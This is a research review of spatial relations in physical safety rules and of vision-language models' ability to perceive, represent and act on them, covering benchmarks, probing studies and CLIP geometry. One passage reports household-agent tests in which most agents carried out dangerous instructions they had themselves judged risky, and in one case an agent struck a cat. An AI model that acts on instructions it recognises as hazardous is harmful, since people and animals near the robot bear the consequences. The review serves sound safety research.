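# Spatial relations in physical safety rules, and whether vision-language agents can represent them

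## What do physical safety rules say about space?

A spatial relation is the position of one thing relative to another, such as a cup above a laptop, bleach inside a cupboard, or a robot within a metre of a person. Many physical safety rules depend on such relations, and people follow most of these rules without measuring anything. Engineers have usually written them for robots in the robot's own coordinates, as a distance to keep or a zone to stay out of. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) that this has often limited robots to geometric rules, such as not hitting the table.

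Researchers are also trying an approach that doesn't require anyone to specify the coordinates of a forbidden zone. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a vision-language agent, a VLM chooses the actions of a robot or simulated body based on what its cameras show. The agent has to infer from a picture of a kitchen and a general rule about liquids and electronics that it must not move a particular cup over a particular laptop.

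Six rules give a fair spread of the relations involved:

- (a) Do not carry liquid above electronics.
- (b) Do not move an object while another rests on it.
- (c) Keep chemicals closed in a container and apart from food.
- (d) Keep flammable things away from heat.
- (e) Stop before coming closer to a person than the stopping distance.
- (f) Do not pass between cones that mark a closed area.

Some of these rules appear in official texts in almost the same words. *Tower scaffolds* (2026), guidance from the British Health and Safety Executive (HSE), forbids moving a tower while people or materials are on it, which is rule (b). For rule (c), the Virginia Administrative Code's *Storage, separation*, part of the state's food regulations, requires poisonous materials to be separate from food "by spacing or partitioning", and not above it. For rule (d), *General Rules for Space Heating with Electricity*,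 a leaflet from the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), gives a minimum distance of 3 feet (0.91 m) between a heater and anything that can burn. Older advice from the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission gives the same distance for bedding, furniture and drapes. It adds that a heater should not stand where a towel could fall on it, so it covers where a towel might land as well as where it hangs.

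Rule (e) comes from factories and building sites. According to US figures cited in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026), 1,034 construction workers died in 2024, 39% of them in transportation and contact incidents, which include being struck by vehicles and machines. Rules (a) and (f) come from robotics research. Brunke and colleagues use the cup and the laptop as their main example for a robot arm. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) tested mobile robots on lines of traffic cones.

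### Topology, direction, distance and support

Topological relations, such as inside, touching and apart, stay the same when objects are stretched or bent. A chemical in a closed bottle is inside it whatever the bottle's shape. Logicians distinguish eight such relations between two regions in the scheme RCC-8. Rule (a) depends on direction, which covers above, below, left and in front of. Rules (d) and (e) depend on distance, and rule (b) depends on support, the relation between a tray and the cup standing on it.

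Some rules fit more than one category. "Apart from food" in rule (c) could mean a distance or a barrier, and the Virginia code accepts either. Rule (f) looks like a rule about direction, but it becomes topological once the closed area has a boundary. Ravichandran and colleagues' system draws that boundary by finding the cones in the camera image and taking their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The robot must then stay outside that region, even though no single cone blocks its way. In their simulations, which included areas closed off by cones, a comparison system that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the 30 unsafe runs.

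Brunke and colleagues treat "above" in a similar way. They take the 3D points that the cameras measured on the laptop, copy them upwards beyond the robot's reach, and fit a smooth surface around the resulting column. A gripper holding a cup of water must stay out of this column, which is mostly empty air, but a gripper holding a dry sponge may enter it. Rule (a) therefore depends on what the gripper is holding as well as on where it is. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) makes the same point about an empty cup and a full one near electronics. A model could judge every spatial relation in the room correctly and still break the rule because it misclassified a full cup as empty.

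Such lists can easily omit support. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi, 2025) sorts the 51 spatial relations found in a set of image descriptions. Among descriptions with a single relation, 2,361 used a "projective" one such as "above" or "to the left", 1,054 used a topological one and 217 used one of proximity. The paper has no category for support, and puts "on top of" under projective and "on" under topological. That is reasonable for finding objects in photographs, but it doesn't capture what matters for rule (b), which is whether the cup will fall when the tray is taken away.

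### Where time and force come in

Whether one object supports another is a question about forces. Zhang, Ge and Renz (2019), in *Support Relation Analysis for Objects in Multiple View RGB-D Images*, answer it with a balance of forces on a stack of objects:

A·f + w = 0, with fⁿ ≥ 0 and |fˢ| ≤ μ·fⁿ

Here f lists the unknown forces at the points of contact, A holds their directions and turning effects, and w is the load from the objects' weights. The two conditions mean that surfaces can push but not pull, and that friction fˢ cannot exceed a fixed fraction μ of the pressing force fⁿ. The stack stands if some f solves the system. To test whether a tray supports a cup, the method removes the forces that the tray exerts on the cup and solves the system again. If no solution remains, the tray is a "core supporter" of the cup. The method found one object that steadied the object beneath it, so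 a supporter is not always below the object it supports. From depth images, the method identified core supporters with 72.5% and 68.2% accuracy on two sets of scenes. Much of the error came from the earlier step of telling the objects apart.

Rule (b) also makes the order of actions matter, because it contains the word "while". Lifting the cup and then moving the tray can leave the room in the same state as doing these in reverse, yet only the first order obeys the rule. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of household agents, therefore requires each safety condition to hold in the state just before the risky action. This is process-level safety, which means meeting every condition at the moment it applies and not only in the final state.

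For rule (e) the distance itself depends on motion. Suppose a robot takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². At 0.5 m/s it travels 0.05 m before the brakes act and another 0.05 m while braking, 0.10 m in all. At 2 m/s the two parts are 0.20 m and 0.80 m, which makes a full metre. The same gap between robot and person can be ample or too small, and a still photograph does not settle which. (Robot safety standards also allow for the person's own movement, and give the result the name protective separation distance.)

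### A kitchen with coordinates

One small scene is enough to try out rules (a), (b), (d) and (e). Distances are in metres. The origin is on the floor under the table's front left corner, as viewed from a robot's camera. The x-axis runs to the camera's right, y runs in the direction the camera points, and z runs upwards. The camera is at (0.80, −1.50, 1.40).

| Object | x | y | z | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
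| Table | 0–1.60 | 0–0.80 | top at 0.75 | wooden |
| Laptop | 0.20–0.55 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.75–0.77 | closed, on the table |
| Tray | 0.90–1.30 | 0.20–0.50 | 0.75–0.77 | on the table |
| Cup | 1.06–1.14 | 0.31–0.39 | 0.77–0.87 | full of water, on the tray |
| Heater | 2.60–3.00 | 0.20–0.60 | 0–0.60 | switched on, on the floor |
| Person | 0.85–1.35 | 1.35–1.85 | 0–1.70 | upright cylinder, facing the camera |

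At the start, nothing is wrong. The heater is 1.00 m from the wooden table, 9 cm more than the fire association's 3-foot minimum. The centre of the cup is 1.00 m from the nearest point of the person. The tray must stay where it is while the cup is on it.

The robot must now carry the cup to the left end of the table, placing the cup's centre at x = 0.10 and y = 0.35. The straight path complies with the rules at both ends but breaks rule (a) in between, because part of the cup is over the laptop while its centre moves from x = 0.59 to x = 0.16. A detour in front of the laptop, at y = 0.15, avoids this. A detour behind it, at y = 0.60, also clears the laptop but brings the cup to about 0.87 m from the person, and whether that is acceptable depends on the robot's speed.

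### Frames of reference

"The left end of the table" is ambiguous because words like "left" and "in front" need a frame of reference, meaning the viewpoint or axes that fix what they mean. For example, a chair might face the camera with a bag beside it on the camera's left. The bag can correctly be described as left of the chair from the camera's viewpoint, or right of the chair from the viewpoint of someone sitting in it.

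*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows linguists in distinguishing three frames of reference. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north. An intrinsic frame uses the sides of the reference object, such as a chair's own left. A relative frame uses the viewpoint of the speaker or someone else in the scene. English speakers who do not specify a frame tend to mean their own viewpoint. Languages differ even within the relative frame. For an object with no front of its own, such as a ball, "in front" means the side nearer the speaker in English and the far side in Hausa.

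None of the six rules contains "left" or "in front". "Above" follows gravity, and Zhang and colleagues note that vertical relations stay stable when the camera moves, provided the ground plane is known, while horizontal relations change greatly. The ambiguity comes from instructions. If the person in the kitchen asks for the cup at "the left end of the table", they probably mean their own left, at x = 1.60, and the route there does not cross the laptop. If the robot uses the camera's left instead, its route crosses over the laptop, even though the request was harmless.

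### From pixels to actions

A VLM receives an image as pixels, rather than a list of coordinates like the one above. Its vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers, together with information about the patch's position. Each vector takes up information from the others as it passes through the encoder's layers. A connecting network then converts the results into the form the language part uses for words. The language part processes the image and question together, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), outputs one, and repeats. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models Zhou examined, the encoder has 32 layers and the language part has 28. No step compares the heights of the cup and the laptop the way a geometry program would, so any representation of that relation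 in the vectors must have been learned in training.

An agent runs this model in a loop of observing, planning and acting. At every step in the test by Yang and colleagues, the VLM receives the current view, the instruction, a list of the relevant objects, the goal in a formal notation and its earlier actions. It answers with one action from a fixed set, such as "place on top" or "toggle off", and may add a caution. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents less information. They get two camera images, the position of the gripper and the outcome of the last actions, but no object coordinates, and must pick the point in the image where the arm should grasp or place. They can also refuse. Some robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a VLM that engineers have retrained to output arm movements directly. The VLAs in this second test could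 not answer in words.

### Three senses of "represent"

Saying that a model "represents" the cup as above the laptop can mean three things. The relation may be *readable*, meaning that someone can recover it from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs), usually with a probe, a small model trained for that purpose. The model may *report* the relation by answering correctly when asked. Or its actions may *depend* on the relation, so that the robot moves differently when the cup is above the laptop than when it is beside it.

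Zhou's experiment shows that the first two can differ widely. It used 355 pairs of edited photographs, with the same worker pasted near an excavator in one and far from it in the other. A probe could tell near from far in scenes it had not trained on, scoring 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.91 for InternVL3.5-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet Qwen labelled 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL labelled 100% of them hazardous. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) notes. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the true relation almost perfectly (0.998) in cases where the models had answered wrongly, but presents this as a test of what information survives, not of what the model uses.

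Agents can also recognise a danger when asked about it and still act unsafely. Chang and colleagues gave twelve VLM agents household instructions that were dangerous in the given scene. When asked directly, ten of the twelve called more than 87% of the instructions risky. When controlling the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused on safety grounds in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra said it was risky to close a microwave with a cat in the door's path, but then planned to close it while keeping clear of the cat, and hit the cat. The plan took the cat into account, so the failure lay somewhere between the plan and the movement. The questions in both this study and Zhou's were about danger. Answering them requires identifying a spatial relation and judging what it can cause, and a wrong answer may come from either part.

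Harmless behaviour is also weak evidence that an agent's actions depend on a spatial relation. Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 2.9% of the dangerous episodes, mainly because it failed at the task in 93.8% of them. To show that dependence, an experimenter has to change the relation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the actions change.

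## Which spatial relations do current models judge correctly in images?

VLMs were once poor at judging even simple relations, such as "under" and "left of". *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) lists the best early scores on two 2023 tests that used everyday photographs as 70.1% on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) and 60.4% on What's Up. The best early score on EmbSpatial, a 2024 test with indoor scenes, was 49.1%. By the middle of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed 90% on EmbSpatial and on another simple test, SpatialBot-Bench, according to *OmniSpatial* (2025). Small models still lag behind. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several retrained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. The best versions in its main comparison reached 80.3% on VSR and 79.1% on EmbSpatial.

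### Left, above, behind and near

Some relations remain harder than others. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. Its test, RocketScience, uses 482 captioned photographs, newly taken so that they could not have been in any model's training data. They form 241 "contrastive" pairs, each showing the same objects in two different arrangements, for instance "a chair to the left of a table" and "a table to the left of a chair". Knowledge of how furniture is usually arranged helps little, because both arrangements appear in the test.

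For each pair, the model must choose the right caption for each of the two photographs and the right photograph for each of the two captions. The group score is the share of pairs for which it makes all four choices correctly.

| | Left–right | Above–below | Depth | Nearness | Order | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
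| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Both scored highest on left and right, which was among GPT-4o's weakest categories, and o4-mini matched the human score there. They did nearly as well on "above", the relation in rule (a). Nearness, which rules (d) and (e) depend on, was o4-mini's weakest category and tied for Gemini's weakest. The nearness scores are all multiples of 0.04, so the category probably has only 25 pairs, in which case the two models differ by two pairs. The gap between the models and the human score is too large to be explained by the small number of pairs.

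The very low scores on this test need careful interpretation. Hoehing and colleagues put chance at 0.17, but guessing independently between two options four times gets all four right only once in sixteen (0.06). A model that always picks the first option scores exactly zero, because the correct option alternates. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.00, yet it got 54% of the relative positions right on the ordinary multiple-choice questions of Wasi and colleagues, where guessing gives 25%. Its zero is probably due largely to a preference for one option.

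### Finding the objects and relating them

To find out why reasoning models did so much better, Hoehing and colleagues separated finding the objects from working out how they relate. They asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to draw a box around each object in the left–right photographs, and checked only whether the boxes were in the correct left–right order. GPT-4o got the order right in 96.1% of cases when the first-named object was on the left and 90.6% when it was on the right. The figures for o4-mini were hardly better, at 96.7% and 95.6%.

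At those rates, GPT-4o would place the objects correctly in both photographs of a pair about 87% of the time, but its group score for left and right was 0.08. A preference for one answer position may again explain some of that gap. Most of it seems to come from the second step, where the model failed to conclude which object was on the left even though it could say where both were. Telling it to reason before answering raised its total score from 0.19 to 0.51, and raised Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.20 to 0.44.

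Yan and colleagues tested whether models judge spatial relations better when they write each object's coordinates into their reasoning. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions in two ways, once with reasoning in words alone and once with coordinates added. After the first stage of training, the coordinates made no significant difference on any of six spatial tests. After a second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the coordinates lowered the score on three of the six, by as much as 5.5 points on VSR. They improved counting by 2 to 4 points.

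In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues tested four open models that already write coordinates, replacing each coordinate with a random one as the model produced it. Accuracy on two spatial tests changed by less than one point, so the models were evidently not using the numbers they wrote. The researchers think coordinates matter only when words can't pick out the object. "The red mug" is enough to identify an object in most kitchens, but no similar phrase picks out one particular brick in a heap of similar bricks.

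### Cluttered photographs

RocketScience acknowledges that its photographs are less cluttered than most real rooms. Wasi and colleagues sought out cluttered scenes, collecting some photographs from the web and taking others themselves. These photographs show 21 objects on average, 12 of them partly hidden. The test has 1,400 questions in six categories, and each question has a four-option version and a free-answer version.

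With options to choose from, people scored 87.6%. The best of the models, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%, and GPT-5-mini was just behind at 54.3%. These are models from 2025, and none of them is near the frontier now. The gap varies with the kind of question:

| Category (multiple choice) | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative positioning | 91.5% | 66.0% (InternVL3.5-72B) |
| Orientation | 91.6% | 60.4% (GPT-5-mini) |
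| Depth and occlusion | 74.1% | 58.3% (o4-mini) |
| Navigation | 87.8% | 56.5% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Size and scale | 88.9% | 55.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking) |
| 3D geometry | 93.7% | 51.3% (o4-mini) |

The scores for individual relations are more useful for safety rules. GPT-5-mini answered 58% of the free-answer questions on direction correctly, but even the best closed models did badly on "proximity gradients" (degrees of nearness), and some large open models scored 9.3%. This agrees with the weak nearness scores on RocketScience. Some of the smaller models got every question about betweenness wrong, and a robot needs that relation to notice that it is about to drive between two cones. The questions closest to rule (b) are about gravity and whether a stack will stay up. On these, reasoning models and models specialised in spatial tasks often scored below 55%, even when given answer options.

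Step-by-step reasoning also helped less here. Models trained to reason did better than their ordinary versions, by 13 points on relative positioning. But telling a model to reason step by step often lowered its accuracy, and only orientation improved consistently. Wasi and colleagues also built a system of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that split the work of finding objects, describing them and mapping their relations. With free-form answers, the system gained 36 points on orientation and lost 24 on depth and occlusion.

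This need not contradict the RocketScience result. In a tidy photograph, a model already locates the two objects correctly, and reasoning lets it work out the relation between them. In a crowded one, it may pick the wrong object or misjudge how far away the object is, and further reasoning then builds on that mistake. A household robot will encounter both kinds of scene, but probably more crowded ones.

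### Someone else's left

All the scores so far are for relations judged from the camera's viewpoint, but the person in the kitchen who asks for the cup at "the left end of the table" sees the table from a different viewpoint.

Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues introduced COMFORT, a test for this ambiguity, in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), which is also the source of the three frames of reference described earlier. They found that VLMs tended to use the speaker's own viewpoint, as English speakers do, and adapted poorly when a question called for another frame of reference. A version of COMFORT in *Constella* (2026) has 12,240 yes/no questions in English.

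*AxisBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2025) reports how 37 models did on a test, also called SpinBench, with 2,599 questions of 51 types. People answered 91.2% correctly. The paper gives scores for separate tasks as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative number is worse than chance.

The better models did well when judging a single picture from the camera's viewpoint. GPT-4.1 scored 0.86 on left and right, 0.82 on front and behind, and 0.96 on which of two objects is farther from the viewer. People scored only 0.62 on that last task. It resembles rule (e) when the camera is mounted on the robot, because distance from the viewer is then distance from the robot. But knowing that a person is nearer than a table doesn't establish whether either is within a metre of the robot.

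Performance dropped when the question moved to another viewpoint. In one task, the model saw a face before and after a turn and had to say which way it had turned. Molmo-7B scored 0.94 when the question used the viewer's left and right, but −0.66 when it used the pictured person's. A score that far below zero means the model usually gave the opposite of the right answer, as it would if it kept using the viewer's left and right. InternVL3-38B, the best model overall, showed the same pattern (0.31 and −0.47). People did better with the pictured person's left and right (0.61) than with the viewer's (0.25). So a person and a robot may well use different frames of reference when neither specifies one.

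Another task was to say how two objects, shown or described from the front, would appear from behind or from one side. Even when the question stated the original relation in words, so that the model had nothing to perceive, GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 for the side view, compared with 0.89 for people. It scored 1.00 for the view from behind, which swaps nearer and farther, so a model can answer by exchanging two words. The side view requires some geometry because it turns nearer and farther into left and right.

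Models were also inconsistent. If the mug is left of the cube, the cube is right of the mug, so a consistent model gets both questions right or both wrong. InternVL3-38B did so for 95.7% of such pairs, GPT-4.1 for 86.1%, and SpaceThinker-3B, a model specialised in spatial reasoning, for 11.1%. Such a low rate suggests that the model tends to give the same answer whichever way round the question is asked.

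Later models cope better with changes of viewpoint. In 2025, OmniSpatial showed o3 ahead of most other models, with 77% of questions from its own viewpoint answered correctly and 48% of those from someone else's, where guessing gives 25%. The *CVT-Bench Results Dashboard* tests five newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on relations after an imagined change of viewpoint. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 score, a measure that counts both false and missed answers, at 93.5%. Across all the models and settings, the change of viewpoint still lowered performance by 15.6% on average. Four of the five models did better when given a written description or a graph of the relations instead of the picture, so a good part of the difficulty is still in recognizing the relations in the picture.

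### "Not" and "and"

Safety rules often involve negation. The Virginia food code forbids storing poisons above food, so a robot has to find a shelf that is not above any food. Tumu and colleagues also examined phrases that contain "not", such as one that describes a fence that is neither black nor on a man's left. Models had to draw a box around the object described. The researchers manually reviewed the errors on 58 phrases with one or two negations that all five of their models had got wrong. In 54 of the 58, at least one model had failed because it missed a "not". DeepSeek-VL2 made this mistake most often.

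This shows that missed negations are a common cause of the failures, but not how often models fail on negation, since the 58 phrases were chosen because every model failed on them. The models are also small or old, and one dates from 2020, so the results don't establish whether current frontier models have the same problem.

The same study also tested phrases that combine relations, as rule (c) does by requiring a chemical to be inside a container *and* apart from food. Qwen2.5-VL found the right object for 71.4% of phrases with one relation, 65.0% with two and 62.8% with three. DeepSeek-VL2 fell from 42.5% to 11.1%. When "and" joined two conditions, models sometimes chose an object that met only one. In one example, most models picked a baseball player who stood to the left of the helmet, as the phrase required, but not to the right of home plate. A safety check that made the same mistake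 would accept a closed bottle of bleach next to bread.

Asking about each condition separately is an obvious precaution, although it doesn't help if the answer to each part is unreliable.

### Why scores can look better than they are

Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions. A model that can answer 40% of the questions and picks one of four options at random for the rest would score about 55%, because it would guess a quarter of the remaining 60% correctly. GPT-5-mini comes close to this in the test by Wasi and colleagues, scoring 40.9% with free answers and 54.3% with options.

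InternVL3.5-72B, which scored highest of the models when given answer options, got 54.9% with them and 23.4% without. Random guessing among the options would have raised its score from 23.4% to only about 43%, so the options must have helped in other ways, perhaps by letting it rule out implausible answers. Training can increase the advantage of having options. After training on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 11 points on the rest in multiple-choice form but only 1 point with free answers.

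Wasi and colleagues conclude that multiple choice can overestimate practical ability. That seems right, but shortcuts don't account for the whole drop in scores from multiple choice to free answers, because people's scores fell too, from 87.6% to 64.9%, nearly the same as the models' average loss of 23.0 points. Free answers are harder for everyone, and the automatic grader, itself a language model, may be stricter than an answer key. The lower scores are probably still the better guide to practical ability, because a robot looking at a table has no list of options to choose from.

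Language habits also raise scores by letting models guess the usual arrangement of objects. Most cups in photographs that include a table are on it, so a model can answer "yes" to "Is the cup on the table?" and usually be right without looking. Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *SpatialChain* with 895 yes/no questions about photographs. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 63%, and GPT-5.4 scored 72.2%. GPT-5.4 was right on 79.7% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 59.3% of those whose answer was "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 87.6% of the "yes" questions and 66.6% of the "no" questions.

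This lean towards "yes" makes the wording of a safety check important. A false "yes" to "Is the heater clear of the curtain?" lets a robot carry on when it should stop, while a false "yes" to "Is the curtain too close to the heater?" causes a false alarm, which is much less dangerous. A designer who doesn't know which way a model leans can ask both questions and stop the robot if the answers conflict.

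Sousa and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of nine models, two of them their own retrained versions, with records of what was in each photograph. Four models scored at least 79% on the questions, yet more than 39% of their correct answers came with reasoning that did not match the scene. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the reasoning, including its own, but its verdicts agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Mismatched reasoning is poor evidence that the model saw the right thing, but it doesn't prove that the model failed to look, since the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

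A cruder check is to remove the image and see whether a model can still answer. *OmniSpatial* reports that GPT-4-turbo, given only the text, correctly answered 43% of the questions about manipulating objects, compared with 25% for random choice. Rooms offer similar clues, since a model that sees a refrigerator can guess that it is probably in or near the kitchen. To reduce such clues, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost on Campus*, moved the test outdoors, to a detailed 3D reconstruction of a university campus. A model saw a photograph of a goal 5 to 25 m away and had to steer there. Gemini 3 Flash stopped within 2.5 m of the goal in 25.7% of 1,500 runs. It came that close at some point in 36.1% of runs, so in about one run in ten it reached the goal area but failed to stop there.

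### The newest models

Gemini 4, GPT-6 and the Claude Fable 5 series came out after most of these experiments and score much higher on general spatial tests. Google reports 87% for Gemini 4 Argon on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial reasoning for robots. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) ranks it ahead of every other frontier model. The small Qwen models that Yan and colleagues retrained scored between 39% and 43% on the same test.

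Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* requires a model to draw floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs of its rooms. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, which matches people but is far from perfect. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 0.544, then Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Combining many views into one layout was recently far beyond these models.

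The jump is largest on BrickVision, which Yan and colleagues designed around objects that can't be singled out in words. The objects have no labels and lie in irregular places, and the model must answer with a point in the image. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15.5%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7%. Moving from Sol to Astra is a larger step up in OpenAI's range than the version numbers suggest, so not all of the gain is progress over time.

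Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* contains 80 questions, and nine of the sixteen models that completed it answered every relational and topological question correctly. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score at 93.8%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%. The paper is about language models, so a perfect score on those questions may show that a model can reason about "inside" and "touching", but not that it can recognize them in images.

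By 2025, the best models had overcome the earlier weakness in judging left and right from the camera's viewpoint. At least one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has also overcome the weakness in building a layout from several views. Models have become much better at taking another viewpoint, but they are still less accurate when they have to do so. It is less clear how well they judge nearness and support, because the ERQA, floor-plan and BrickVision results are totals that combine different relations. A model could score 87% overall and judge "above" almost perfectly, yet still often misjudge whether a towel is too close to a heater.

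SpinBench, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't help with this either, because it leaves out containment, support and vertical relations, which rules (a), (b) and (c) depend on. The evidence for each rule therefore comes from a mixture of tests, most of them on older models.

| Rule | Relation | Best recent evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Liquid and electronics | Above | o4-mini 0.91 on vertical pairs, people 0.98 (Hoehing and colleagues) | September 2025 |
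| (b) Moving a loaded object | Resting on | Reasoning and specialised models often below 55% on gravity and stability (Wasi and colleagues) | February 2026 |
| (c) Chemicals and food | Inside | Qwen2.5-VL found 72.9% of objects described by a topological relation, a group that includes "inside" (Tumu and colleagues) | November 2025 |
| (c) and (d) Food, heat | Near, apart from | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.76 on nearness pairs, people 1.00 (Hoehing and colleagues) | September 2025 |
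| (e) Robot and person | Within a set distance | Indirect: Gemini 3 Flash stopped within 2.5 m of a goal in 25.7% of runs (Zheng and colleagues) | November 2026 |
| (f) Cones | Between | Some smaller models 0% with free answers (Wasi and colleagues) | February 2026 |

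## Is a misjudged relation missing from the model or present but unused?

When a VLM fails to detect that a cup is above a laptop in an image of a kitchen table, the error can arise at several points. The image encoder may not have recorded which object was higher. The encoder may have recorded it, but the network connecting it to the language model may have lost the information. Or the information may have reached the language model, but the model based its answer on something else, such as where cups usually stand.

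The cause of a misjudged relation matters because a better encoder won't help a model that already has the information but doesn't use it. Accuracy scores rarely reveal the cause. On RocketScience, GPT-4o could locate both objects and still name the wrong one as the left one, which suggests that the information was present in the model. To determine the cause more reliably, researchers have to examine the vectors inside the model.

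### Why "cup above laptop" resembles "laptop above cup"

Many VLMs take their image encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) or one of its successors, such as SigLIP. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a caption into a vector with the same number of coordinates. It scores an image and a caption by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

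Training uses large batches of images with their captions, 32,768 pairs at a time in the original CLIP. For each image, it raises the score of the image's own caption and lowers the scores of all the others in the batch. Those other captions are mostly about different subjects, such as dogs, beaches or trains, so the words "cup" and "laptop" are enough to pick out the right one. A batch rarely contains the same caption with the two objects swapped, so training does little to teach the model to tell the two versions apart.

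Suppose the text network represents a phrase as the sum of its word vectors, with cup = (1, 0, 0), laptop = (0, 1, 0) and above = (0, 0, 1). Both "cup above laptop" and "laptop above cup" then become (1, 1, 1), so every image gets the same score with either phrase.

Real text networks do take word order into account. So suppose instead that the two captions differ slightly in a third coordinate, while photographs of the two arrangements differ slightly in a fourth:

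| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Caption "cup above laptop" | (1, 1, 0.2, 0) |
| Caption "laptop above cup" | (1, 1, −0.2, 0) |
| Photograph, cup above laptop | (1, 1, 0, 0.2) |
| Photograph, laptop above cup | (1, 1, 0, −0.2) |

Every photograph now has a cosine of 0.98 with every caption, so matching is still no better than chance. Yet the relation is present in all four vectors. A probe trained on the photographs would learn to use the fourth coordinate and sort them perfectly.

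### Relations that captions cannot reach

CLIP similarly encodes which object has which colour, but makes little use of this when matching images to captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested it on three sets of artificial two-object scenes. CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50–56% of the time. But probes recovered a given object's colour from the image vector alone with 95–99% accuracy, and from the text vector with at least 99%. A linear transformation of the text vectors, trained on captions with swapped colours, improved the matching.

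*Discarded or Unreachable?*, from November 2026, looks for the same failure with left and right in ten CLIP-type encoders. Its method relies on mirror images. Flipping a photograph swaps left and right, so the useful part of the photograph's vector z is the part that changes sign under the flip:

z⁻ = ½ (z(photograph) − z(mirror image))

On clean photographs of two objects, a probe applied to z⁻ distinguished left from right with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Matching the photographs to captions scored only 0.47 to 0.51. The captions' wording did not cause these low scores, at least for most encoders. For nine of the ten encoders, a search through a million captions found no pair that worked. For the tenth, the best pair reached a median of 0.68.

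The paper explains this with the geometry of the small example. The average margin by which the correct caption wins is the product of three numbers: the length of the difference between "left" and "right" images, the length of the difference between their captions, and the cosine of the angle between those differences. In the example, both lengths are 0.4 and the cosine is 0, so the margin is 0. In the real encoders, the angle between the caption difference and the image direction that separates left from right was always within five degrees of 90. A formula based on these quantities also predicted matching accuracy for vertical relations with an average error of 0.022, across encoders whose accuracy ranged from 0.505 to 0.728. This is stronger evidence for the formula than its success on left and right, where it only had to predict scores near chance.

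The paper also reports cases where the relation was actually missing from the image vector. CLIP has to merge its patch vectors into one, which is called pooling. If the upper patch contains a cup, (1, 0), and the lower one a laptop, (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), whichever object is on top. The researchers pasted cut-out objects onto plain backgrounds and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees. The merged vector showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but on nine of the ten encoders it did not show which object was in which position. The patch vectors still did, with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.99 in distinguishing the four possible arrangements.

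The result was similar for cluttered photographs from VSR. Probes on the merged vector scored 0.48–0.54 for left and right, while a readout from the patches scored 0.72–0.75.

That readout is also the paper's fix. It multiplies each patch vector by the patch's position before averaging. If the upper patch's position is +1 and the lower one's is −1, a cup above a laptop gives (0.5, −0.5), and the reverse arrangement gives (−0.5, 0.5). The request "cup above laptop" becomes cup minus laptop, or (1, −1), which scores 1 with the first image and −1 with the second. The method needs no training, and in a collection of 118,287 photographs it raised accuracy on left and right from 0.51–0.53 to 0.81–0.96 when the wrong photographs showed the same kinds of objects in the opposite arrangement.

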